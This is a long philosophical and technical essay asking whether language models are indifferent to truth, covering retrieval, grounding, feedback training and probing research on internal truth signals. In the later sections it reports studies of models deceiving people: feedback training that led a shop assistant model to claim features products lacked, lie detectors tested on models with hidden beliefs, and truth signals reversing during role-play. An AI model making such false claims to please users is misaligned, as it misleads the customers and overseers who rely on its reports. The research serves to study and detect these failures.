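The evidence of failure came from early systems. In one 2023 test, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson connected GPT-4 to Wolfram Alpha, a program that performs calculations. According to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, this moderately improved its answers to simple mathematical questions, but it still made regular mistakes, especially on multi-step problems. GPT-4 often failed to phrase a problem in a form that Wolfram Alpha could use. For search engines and other databases, Hicks, Humphries and Slater relied on a 2023 comparison of chatbots for healthcare, and reported that models were still fairly likely to give fake information unless they received very specific instructions.

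Retrieval works much better now. Search removes most errors on short factual questions. Many errors remain on harder questions, but it is no longer fair to say that retrieval has "failed".

This removes some support for the rest of the argument. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reasoned that if models were misperceiving the world, connecting them to real sources should help. It had not helped much, so they concluded that misperception was the wrong diagnosis. They also argued that people who think of a model as a bullshitter will predict its mistakes better than people who think of it as hallucinating, and that the second group will waste effort on fixing its inputs. But fixing the inputs has since proved to be one of the most effective remedies.

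Their account also explains this success, because a page with the right year makes the right year the most likely continuation. But if the account fits both the failure and the success of retrieval, neither result is evidence for it.

### Whether the training task settles what a model represents

The second claim, that nobody designed the models to represent the world, is easier to defend for the models of 2022 than for current search products. Bergstrom and West similarly object in *Blue Links Matter* that language models "are not designed to retrieve information" but to generate plausible text. But engineers design search agents to retrieve information. Jin and colleagues, for example, rewarded their agents only for a correct final answer, so plausible text with the wrong answer received no reward.

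Even if a model is trained only to predict text, the claim about design does not settle what the model represents. Natural selection favored animals that left more offspring, whether or not their beliefs were accurate. Yet animals have eyes and brains that represent their surroundings, because being able to locate food and predators tends to help them reproduce. Similarly, a model could come to represent the layout of a city because this helps it predict the next word in a set of directions.

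Hicks, Humphries and Slater can hardly dismiss this kind of reasoning, because their case for hard bullshit depends on it. They suggested that selecting a program for human-sounding text might give it the goal of seeming human. If so, the same selection might also give it representations that serve that goal. They would probably answer that such a program tracks truth only when doing so helps it seem human. But even then, it must represent something about the world to track truth at all.

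Probes have found some evidence that models' internal activations differ between true and false statements. Even a clear difference would not prove that a model aims at truth. Similarly, a newspaper could keep an accurate archive and still print whatever its readers liked. So a critic could give up the second claim and keep the third.

### Grounding in documents and grounding in the world

Companies often describe models that search as "grounded", which can make it sound as if search connects the model to reality. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five senses of the word. Retrieval provides what they call epistemic grounding, which connects words to information in a store of knowledge. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, did this when it looked up a patient's symptoms in its database of medical facts and rules. Referential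 grounding connects words to things in the world, as when "Paris" refers to the actual city.

A system can have epistemic grounding without referential grounding. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem with a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner can keep looking up strings of symbols and finding more strings, but never gets to the things they stand for. A bigger dictionary or a Chinese encyclopedia would not help. If a language model is in the learner's position, connecting it to a database gives it more symbols but does not link them to things in the world.

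Bender and Koller told a similar story about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages of two castaways, then cuts the cable and answers them itself. It writes about coconuts without having connected the word to a coconut. Bender and Koller expected it to fail eventually, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible replies to such questions, so they changed the story to allow for an octopus that is never found out.

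They still argue that some language models can avoid the problem. On their view, a word's reference depends on the right kind of causal history, and a model can have one without a body or a camera. Pictures alone would not be enough, because connecting the word "coconut" to an image only connects one representation to another. The best candidates are models that developers have trained further on human feedback. Suppose an evaluator who knows France marks down an answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Lyon. The tower's actual location has then helped shape the model's weights through the evaluator's judgment, without the need for a database.

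*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. It achieves less than the word "grounded" suggests. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming models have any conception of truth or falsity. Reference is also as necessary for a false statement as for a true one. "The Supreme Court decided *Brown* in 1955" is false only because "*Brown*" refers to a case that the Court decided in 1954. A model could copy that sentence from a document, which would give it epistemic grounding, and its words could refer to the real Court and case, but it would still be wrong. Neither kind of grounding gives the model a reason to prefer the right year.

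### Whether training for accuracy changes the aim

Some critics think the training that follows pretraining makes the indifference worse. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human feedback rewards qualities people like in an answer, such as fluency, helpfulness and tone, and that none of these encodes truth. The model therefore learns to seem reliable, a condition the paper calls "structural indifference". *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth, and reports that training on human feedback made models more indifferent.

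*Machine Bullshit* is good evidence that some feedback training moves models in the wrong direction. But the claim that truth has no effect on the reward is too strong. An evaluator who notices a wrong date will usually prefer the answer with the right one, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on such preferences can connect a model's words to the world. Human feedback reflects both the facts and people's tastes, and how much it reflects each depends on how carefully the evaluators check the answers.

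Developers can also reward accuracy more directly, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained models against retrieved pages. In that training, a false statement did affect the weights if a retrieved page contradicted it.

It is harder to say whether such training makes truth the model's aim, because the model could just learn to agree with the pages. Teachers face a similar uncertainty when they grade students against a textbook. A student who wants to know what happened and one who only wants good grades will write the same answers as long as the textbook is right. If the textbook misprints a date, the first student might look it up elsewhere, while the second will repeat the misprint.

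A model that aimed at truth would search again, or at least mention the conflict, when a page wrongly dated *Brown* to 1955. Chen and colleagues' training would not reward this if the verifier saw only the faulty page. This shows what the training encourages but doesn't establish what the model has learned. People also learn much from imperfect sources, such as textbooks and teachers' corrections, and some still come to care about truth. An imperfect training signal therefore can't prove that a system is indifferent to truth.

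Perhaps the people who make the model are the ones who aim at truth. *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an article in Wabash College's student newspaper, The Bachelor, considers the objection that companies must care about truth because nobody would pay so much for unreliable models. It calls this a good point with a subtle error, and holds that everything a model produces is bullshit even if most of it is true. The objection does have a weakness, since customers can reward only accuracy they can notice, and a false answer that nobody checks costs the company nothing. A company can also care deeply about truth without its model aiming at it.

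### Indifference in something that cannot care

The article *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, which involves indifference to truth, to something that is not an agent. The three had expected an objection of this kind and admitted that a rock cannot care about truth either, though nobody would call it a bullshitter. They replied that ChatGPT differs from a rock because it produces text that looks like a series of claims, and its designers built it to be convincing.

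Fisher does not think this is enough. The wind in the trees can sound like someone saying "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything. On the usual view, saying something requires certain intentions. If a language model has no intentions, it says nothing, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

She solves this by dropping mental states from the definition. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a request for facts with a claim whose truth it has not assessed. By this definition, a model is bullshitting if it simply predicts the next word, but not if it first checks its answer against outside sources. This is the most direct reply to the argument about databases, because it means retrieval could stop a model from bullshitting.

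Fisher gives an example of the difference. In October 2023, she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT gave a detailed account, set in the summer of 1992, in which he emerged with a good-natured smile. When she asked again a month later, ChatGPT answered that there was no record of the event. She first thought that it had begun checking its answers, but it probably had not, because other users could still get false accounts. The second response still illustrates what a check could achieve.

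She requires only that the checking process take some account of truth. The answer may still be false and the sources poor, just as a person who sincerely repeats something from a bad book is mistaken but not bullshitting. She even allows that a model that checked its claims and released only the false ones would be doing something more like lying than bullshitting.

This reply works better for some systems than for others. When she discusses retrieval, she has in mind a claim that the software fetches for the user, rather than one the model freely generates. In most retrieval systems, the model still generates the answer and can ignore or alter what the documents contain. A system that compares the finished answer with the documents, like the one Mulakkayala and colleagues built, fits her definition better.

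Even then, it is unclear that the system assesses truth. A program could check answers against Sherlock Holmes stories by the same steps it would use to check them against medical guidelines. With the guidelines, it would assess truth only in the sense that someone chose documents that are mostly true. Shah and Bender recount that in 2021 Google answered a question about the ugliest language in India with a snippet naming Kannada, which tens of millions of people speak. The software had retrieved the claim from a web page, so by Fisher's standard it may have avoided bullshitting. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could fairly reply that no step in the process addressed whether the claim was true, or whether the question even had an answer.

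### Judging the answer instead of the process

The philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) prefer to set aside a model's attitudes and look only at what it produces. Wyatt sets out their three reasons in *Output first*. First, models tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing a model to a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person, because the human could care about truth and the model perhaps could not. Third, an account that counts every answer as bullshit fails to separate useless answers from useful ones.

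Wyatt illustrates the last point with two requests. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth, and it lists five that do not exist. He asks Claude to review a draft as a strict referee would, and the review identifies real flaws he had missed. Most people would call only the first response bullshit, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both bullshit.

He then proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims, and that an entity is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. On this definition, retrieval can change whether a model is bullshitting. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered HalluHard's research questions without search, most of its claims lacked a supporting source, but only a minority did when it answered with search. If we count the unsupported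 claims as bullshit, the model was bullshitting without search and not with it. The comparison is loose because a true claim with a bad citation may still help the reader.

The table shows how the three accounts would classify answers about the year of *Brown*:

| Answer | Hicks, Humphries and Slater | Fisher | Wyatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1954", from memory and unchecked | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
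| "1954", checked against a correct document | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| "1955", checked against a wrong document | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |

In the last row, a careful historian who repeats a misprint from a trusted book has made an honest mistake. Because Wyatt's definition judges only the answer, she has produced bullshit, though she was not bullshitting. The first row has the opposite problem, since a lucky guess and a well-researched answer are classified the same way. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the year, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the next answer, because that depends on how the system arrived at this one. Wyatt does not consider Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons decisive, and allows that a more sophisticated account of the process might answer two of them.

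### Reliable instruments

People learn the temperature from thermometers, which do not aim at truth. One possible reply to the objection is that a system with retrieval does not need to aim at truth either, if it is right often enough. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, offers some support for this reply. It holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not that process includes a desire to get things right.

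A thermometer works because its reading changes when the temperature does. Similarly, the answers of a model with retrieval change when its documents do. When Lewis and colleagues swapped one year's Wikipedia for another's, their system's answers about world leaders changed too. But Wikipedia reflected changes in the world only because its editors kept it up to date. The model is therefore more like an encyclopedia with a very flexible index than a thermometer, and an encyclopedia's aims belong to the people who write and correct it, not to the book.

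This is a good reply when the documents are reliable and the system copies them accurately. A doctor who looks up a dose in a well-edited database does not need the software to care about patients. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept this, because they claim that models are indifferent to truth, not that indifferent systems can't be useful. But the reply undercuts the practical advice they drew from their claim, to be wary of relying on any of a model's answers. If one system is right 99% of the time and another 60%, a sensible user will treat them differently, even if neither cares about truth.

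A speaker also differs from an instrument because she vouches for what she says. If a friend tells you a date, you can blame her if she was careless. Philosophers call this way of learning testimony. In *Cut the Bullshit*, Flenady and Sparrow (2025) reject the idea that generative AI, used as a university tutor, can be a responsible partner in learning. They draw on Frankfurt and on Plato's scepticism about writing. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a written text cannot explain or defend itself when a reader questions it.

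A chatbot responds to questions, but it might defend a false statement as fluently as a true one. Still, the complaint about responsibility also applies to an encyclopedia, and readers deal with it by holding the editors responsible. A model that cites its sources lets readers do something similar, but if a source doesn't exist or doesn't support the statement, nobody has vouched for it.

### Telling good sources from bad ones

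The usual reply to the comparison with instruments is that a model that depends on its documents can't detect errors in them, just as a thermometer can't detect its own faults. In a vetted library, the editors have already dealt with most of this problem. On the open web, someone has to judge the pages, and if the model gives a single answer, the user may never see the pages it rejected.

Shah and Bender gave an example in which every page is accurate but the answer may still be wrong. A person in the United States asks for the number of a 24-hour nurse advice line. Many health websites say that "you" can call their nurses day or night, but each offer covers only the organization's own patients or the members of a particular insurance plan. Shah and Bender expected a language model to give one of these numbers, or make one up, without mentioning who could use it. An ordinary list of results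 would show which organization ran each site, so the user might notice that this mattered. Shah and Bender therefore wanted search tools that help people tell sources apart, and thought that tools that give a single answer take away the chance to do so.

Current models may well handle the question about the nurse, and they have some ability to judge sources. The models that Wu and colleagues tested followed correct passages more often than false ones, and search helped GPT-5 on SealQA despite the misleading pages. A thermometer cannot reject a bad reading in a comparable way. People sometimes misjudge sources as well, and they too judge a new claim partly by how well it fits what they already believe.

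The rejoinder's remaining point is about plausibility. In Wu and colleagues' olanzapine example, GPT-4o rejected an absurd dose but accepted a plausible wrong one. A person who cared about the patient might also accept the plausible dose at first, but would have a reason to check it elsewhere, because it could still do harm. A search agent can check elsewhere too. Whether it does so when nothing looks wrong depends on its training and instructions, and rewarding it for agreeing with the first page it finds does not encourage it to open another.

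## Experiments that look for a representation of truth inside models

A model that represents truth and one that merely copies well can give the same answer, so it is hard to tell them apart from their answers alone. Researchers have therefore studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In simple cases, they have found a signal in the activations that separates true statements from false ones and influences the model's output. But the signal often fails on unfamiliar kinds of text, and it can reverse during a conversation. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, two methods give conflicting evidence about whether the model represents the document's claim as true or false.

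### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal signal should meet to count as a belief. A signal can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Herrmann and Levinstein's first requirement is accuracy. The signal should usually be right about things the model has had every chance to learn, such as which country Paris is in, though it may be wrong about harder questions. They want beliefs to help explain why models perform well, and mostly false beliefs could not do that.

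Coherence means that the signal should be consistent with logic and unaffected by wording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent signal can't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

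Uniformity requires the same signal to work across subjects. If it works for statements about cities but not for statements about numbers, researchers can't rely on it in areas where they don't already know the answers, which is where they most want to use it.

The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the signal to produce its output. Suppose a prompt asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it probably relied on the signal. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs also help a deceiver, so a model could meet all four conditions without aiming at truth.

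### A truth direction in two dimensions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of truth with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. They wrote lists of plain statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and gave them to models from the Llama 2 family.

Marks and Tegmark first had to find which of the model's activations to study. They took a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Some replacements moved the model's verdict toward "TRUE". Several of these were at the end of the statement, including its final period, where the model has already processed the whole claim. Marks and Tegmark used the activations from this part of the statement.

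Their probe needs little more than averaging. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones:

truth direction = average for true statements − average for false statements

Once the data are centered, the probe classifies a new statement by taking the dot product of the statement's activation with this direction. A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false".

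Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second measures how strongly the two place names are associated, with 2 for "Paris" and "France" and −2 for "Paris" and "Japan". The researcher sees the numbers but doesn't know what they mean. If she trains the probe only on the first two statements in the table, its direction is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). The score for "Paris is in France" is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10.

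| Statement | Activation | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |

The probe classifies both plain statements correctly and both negated ones wrongly, because it relies mostly on word association. If she trains it on all four statements, the association cancels out. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the direction becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four correctly.

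### Early probes and negated statements

Real probes had failed in much this way. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without telling it which statements were true. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No", and required the probabilities of truth that the probe gave the two versions to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this rule by giving every statement 0.5, so they added a second penalty. For a pair with probabilities *p* and *q*, the total penalty is

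(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

A confident, consistent pair such as 0.9 and 0.1 gets a penalty of only 0.01. The uncertain pair 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gets 1.13. The rule is clever because it needs no answer key, but it can't distinguish truth from falsehood, since a probe that swapped "true" and "false" throughout would get the same penalties.

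Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell took the more ordinary approach of training a probe on labeled statements, none of which contained negations. Herrmann and Levinstein report that neither method handled negation when they tested both in an earlier study. On common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after training on other negated sentences. The consistency rule was too weak to single out truth, because "most Westerners believe this" satisfies it about as well as "this is true".

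Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements in their training data, which helped. Their probes also transferred between very different subjects. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean. This is good evidence of some uniformity across subjects, though in some models and layers, true and false statements separated along different directions in different datasets. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites later work that found a general truth direction and a second one that depends on whether the statement is negated, rather like the two numbers in the Paris example.

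These experiments all used simple statements and models that are now old. They showed that early probes could detect something other than truth, and that better training data could correct some of these errors.

### Changing the direction and watching the output

A probe might find information the model never uses. To test this, Marks and Tegmark gave the model statements about Spanish words and had it label each one "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. In the Paris example, adding (2, 0) to "Paris is in Japan" turns (−1, −2) into (1, −2), which is the activation of a true statement.

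They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the change raises the second figure to 0.5. The effect is then (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.79. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

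| How they found the direction | False made "TRUE" | True made "FALSE" |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, statements about cities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Burns and colleagues' rule, same statements | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The directions in the first row came from statements about cities but also changed the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish, so they captured something more general than geography. Logistic regression, a standard way of training a classifier, labeled the Spanish statements roughly as accurately, but the direction it found had much less effect on the model's output. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction to produce its output.

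The direction in the last row came from text that was neither true nor false, only likely or unlikely, yet changing it also had a large effect. Part of what the researchers changed may therefore have been plausibility. But plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because likely endings to negated statements tend to be false. For example, the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, whereas probes trained on true and false statements could classify them.

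### Detectors that fail on new data

If models had a general truth signal that was easy to find, a detector trained on one kind of error should catch others. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested this on several detectors that use activations, including Sun and colleagues' detector, which compares how much a model draws on its document with how much it draws on its memory.

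That detector had done well on RAGTruth, the collection of hand-marked answers, but mostly by telling the types of task apart. Dubanowska and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 hallucinated in 86% of its responses there when describing structured data, compared with 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarizing. They wrote a rule that labels every description of structured data a hallucination and every other response sound. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this rule scored 0.71, and the detector scored 0.73 to 0.75. When tested within each of the three tasks separately, one version of the detector scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58.

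The other methods did no better on new data. A simple probe scored 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 when Dubanowska and colleagues applied it to SQuAD, a different set of questions.

This is strong evidence against these detectors but only indirect evidence about whether models represent truth. The labels in RAGTruth record whether a document supports an answer, so a detector trained on them is trained to detect unfaithfulness to the document. A detector can also fail because it learned the wrong cue, even if a better one was available.

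*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared models' internal states for correct answers and two kinds of false ones, those based on associations the model had learned and those with little connection to the subject. A model that wrongly dates *Brown v. Board of Education* to 1955 might be making the first kind of error, since the Court did issue a *Brown* decision that year. The internal states for such errors looked almost the same as those for correct recall, while those for unconnected errors looked different. A detector that relies on internal states could therefore catch a wild guess about an obscure case but miss the wrong date for a famous one. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning and concluded that the separation between true and false statements inside models depends on superficial resemblance to the training text.

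*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs in training, and on these every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. The paper concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

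### When a model's claims depart from its confidence

*Machine Bullshit* approaches the question from the other side, by asking whether a model's claims follow from what it seems to believe. Its Bullshit Index compares two things for each statement: the probability the model gives to the statement being true, and whether the model asserts it. The index is

1 − |correlation between confidence and claims|

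The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter. Suppose a shopping assistant answers questions about whether four products have some feature:

| Confidence that the feature is present | Honest | Indifferent | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" |
| 0.8 | "Yes" | "No" | "No" |
| 0.2 | "No" | "No" | "Yes" |
| 0.1 | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| **Correlation** | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |
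| **Index** | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The liar scores as low as the honest assistant because its claims depend just as closely on its confidence. This matches Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit.

In a simulated shop, the model's prompt contained product information that the customer couldn't see. Training on feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. When the prompt listed a feature as absent, the rate at which Llama 3 claimed the product had it rose from 12% before the training to 68% afterward. When the prompt didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 21% to 85%. The paper concludes that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

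Better retrieval would not have helped, because the model already had the correct information in its input. The result also suggests that a model can have usable information about what is true and still give answers that don't depend on it.

However, the study measured "belief" from the models' outputs rather than their activations, by asking a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of the answer's first token. Different measures of confidence can disagree. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which token probabilities tracked whether an answer was correct, while the confidence that models expressed in words better predicted whether they would later give the answer or withhold it. The feedback training was also narrow and the models were small, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about current chatbots.

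### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Recent models still often answer from a false passage rather than from memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 followed a contradicting document 84% of the time, even after committing to its own answer. But the output doesn't show whether the activations still represent the document's claim as false.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a truth signal responds to earlier text. They gave Llama 2 school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest day falls in June or December, with and without premises. A probe trained without premises gave the answers an average probability of about 0.5. This rose to 0.78 when premises supported an answer and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it, so the signal does follow the text in the prompt.

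The probe also responds to text that should not affect it. Random characters in place of the premises moved its output about as much as the real premises did. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved this problem. Schouten and colleagues also compared versions of another model, OLMo, with and without training to follow instructions. The version with this training was more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they contradicted its own assessment. Chatbots receive this kind of training, so their truth signals may be especially likely to register the claims on a retrieved page as true.

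Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far a document turns the truth direction. They computed a direction for each statement with and without a document, then took the angle between the two. At zero degrees the directions are the same, and at 90 degrees they have nothing in common. The two directions in the Paris example, (2, 4) and (2, 0), are 63 degrees apart.

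Documents that contradicted the model's memory turned the direction more than documents that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama 3.1, contradicting documents turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. Agreeing documents turned it about as much as irrelevant text, or less. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that a retrieval system could treat an unusually large angle as a warning that a document conflicts with the model's memory. The angle doesn't show whether the document or the memory is right, or whether the signal now matches the document. Because the prompts instructed the model to support or refute each statement, the directions may also partly reflect those instructions.

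Sutradhar and Roger (2026) came closer to an answer in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* by putting false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, including absurd ones such as light travelling more slowly than sound. They then used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were much more prominent with a false fact in the prompt than with no fact. By this measure, the signal tracked what is actually true rather than what the prompt stated.

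Training a model to accept what its prompt contains can also remove its internal signal that a statement there is false. Sutradhar and Roger showed this with a kind of training that nobody uses for search products. They fine-tuned the model on documents about many invented facts, with each document's fact in the prompt. Afterward, the signal no longer marked false facts in that part of the prompt as false, even ones that were not in the training data. With 10,000 training facts, the model treated unseen false facts as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%.

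A result in *Believe It or Not* (2025) seems to conflict with theirs. When a prompt supplied a false fact, an ordinary truth probe tended to classify that fact as true on multiple-choice items. A system prompt that encouraged the model to scrutinize its beliefs weakened this effect, more so for facts from the prompt than for facts learned through fine-tuning.

Both results could be right if the two methods measure different things. A reader of a Sherlock Holmes story can keep track of where Holmes lives while knowing he never existed. A model might similarly have one signal for what is true according to the prompt and another for what conflicts with its training. These would correspond to faithfulness and factuality, a distinction that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also applies to probes. Researchers need false documents to tell the two signals apart, because both give the same result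 on true ones.

Two parts of a model's input can also conflict. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studied models that judge whether an agent's last step worked, when the written record may not match what happened. On phone tasks, probes of the activations scored 0.77 to 0.80 at detecting the real outcome, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59. Yet the models' own scores favored the record. This result partly meets the accuracy condition but not the condition of use, because the paper didn't show that the models rely on the evidence the probes found.

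### Conversations that reverse the signal

Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a belief must remain stable during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a truth signal may not remain stable. They trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3, using simple yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of wrong answers. The signal reversed, and the probe classified false answers as true.

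The probe might have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on examples that included opposite day. The new probe worked on opposite day but still failed in longer conversations, including one in which the model came to describe itself as conscious and another in which it talked about chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe's signal stayed roughly stable for basic science questions but reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy also fell, from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

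Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect. In a scripted argument between two sides, the signal switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues favor the explanation that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing over the idea that its beliefs change. The effect was strongest in the largest of the three Gemma models they tested and slight in the smallest.

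Science-fiction stories in the prompt shifted the signal much less, probably because they were clearly fiction. A retrieved web page is neither role-play by the model nor obvious fiction, so it is unclear which result applies to it. The researchers used few conversations and measured activations only after adding an answer to the prompt, so they could not confirm that the signal had caused the model's behavior.

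A reversed signal also doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* argues that a probe trained only where the model answers truthfully can't distinguish "this is correct" from "this is what I should output". When the two differ, the probe may detect the second even though the first is still represented elsewhere in the activations. In the paper's experiment, such probes still detected the correct answer in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar with opposite day and still saw reversals, so whether this works may depend on which contexts the training includes.

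### Truth or consensus

Even a stable signal could track what most people believe rather than what is true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from "commonly believed", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. This problem is hard to avoid because, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, a test of accuracy needs statements whose truth researchers already know and the model should know too. That requirement excludes open questions, such as whether humans have free will, and leaves mostly settled facts, on which truth and consensus agree.

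One way to separate truth from consensus is to use beliefs that were once common. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods that they did not. The direction that separated these two groups was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so truth probes detect a different signal from the one for what a past era accepted. But they may still detect today's consensus, which the training text mainly reflects. The paper also warns that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

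*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also tests probes on statements that are neither true nor false, or that the model could not have learned about. A truth probe should not label these statements true or false. One that does so confidently must be responding to something other than truth, perhaps to how familiar the statements sound.

The vote on overruling *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* would be a harder test, because many news stories give the wrong count. A signal that tracked consensus might flag a rare page that misdates *Brown*, but it could favor the common mistake about the *Casey* vote.
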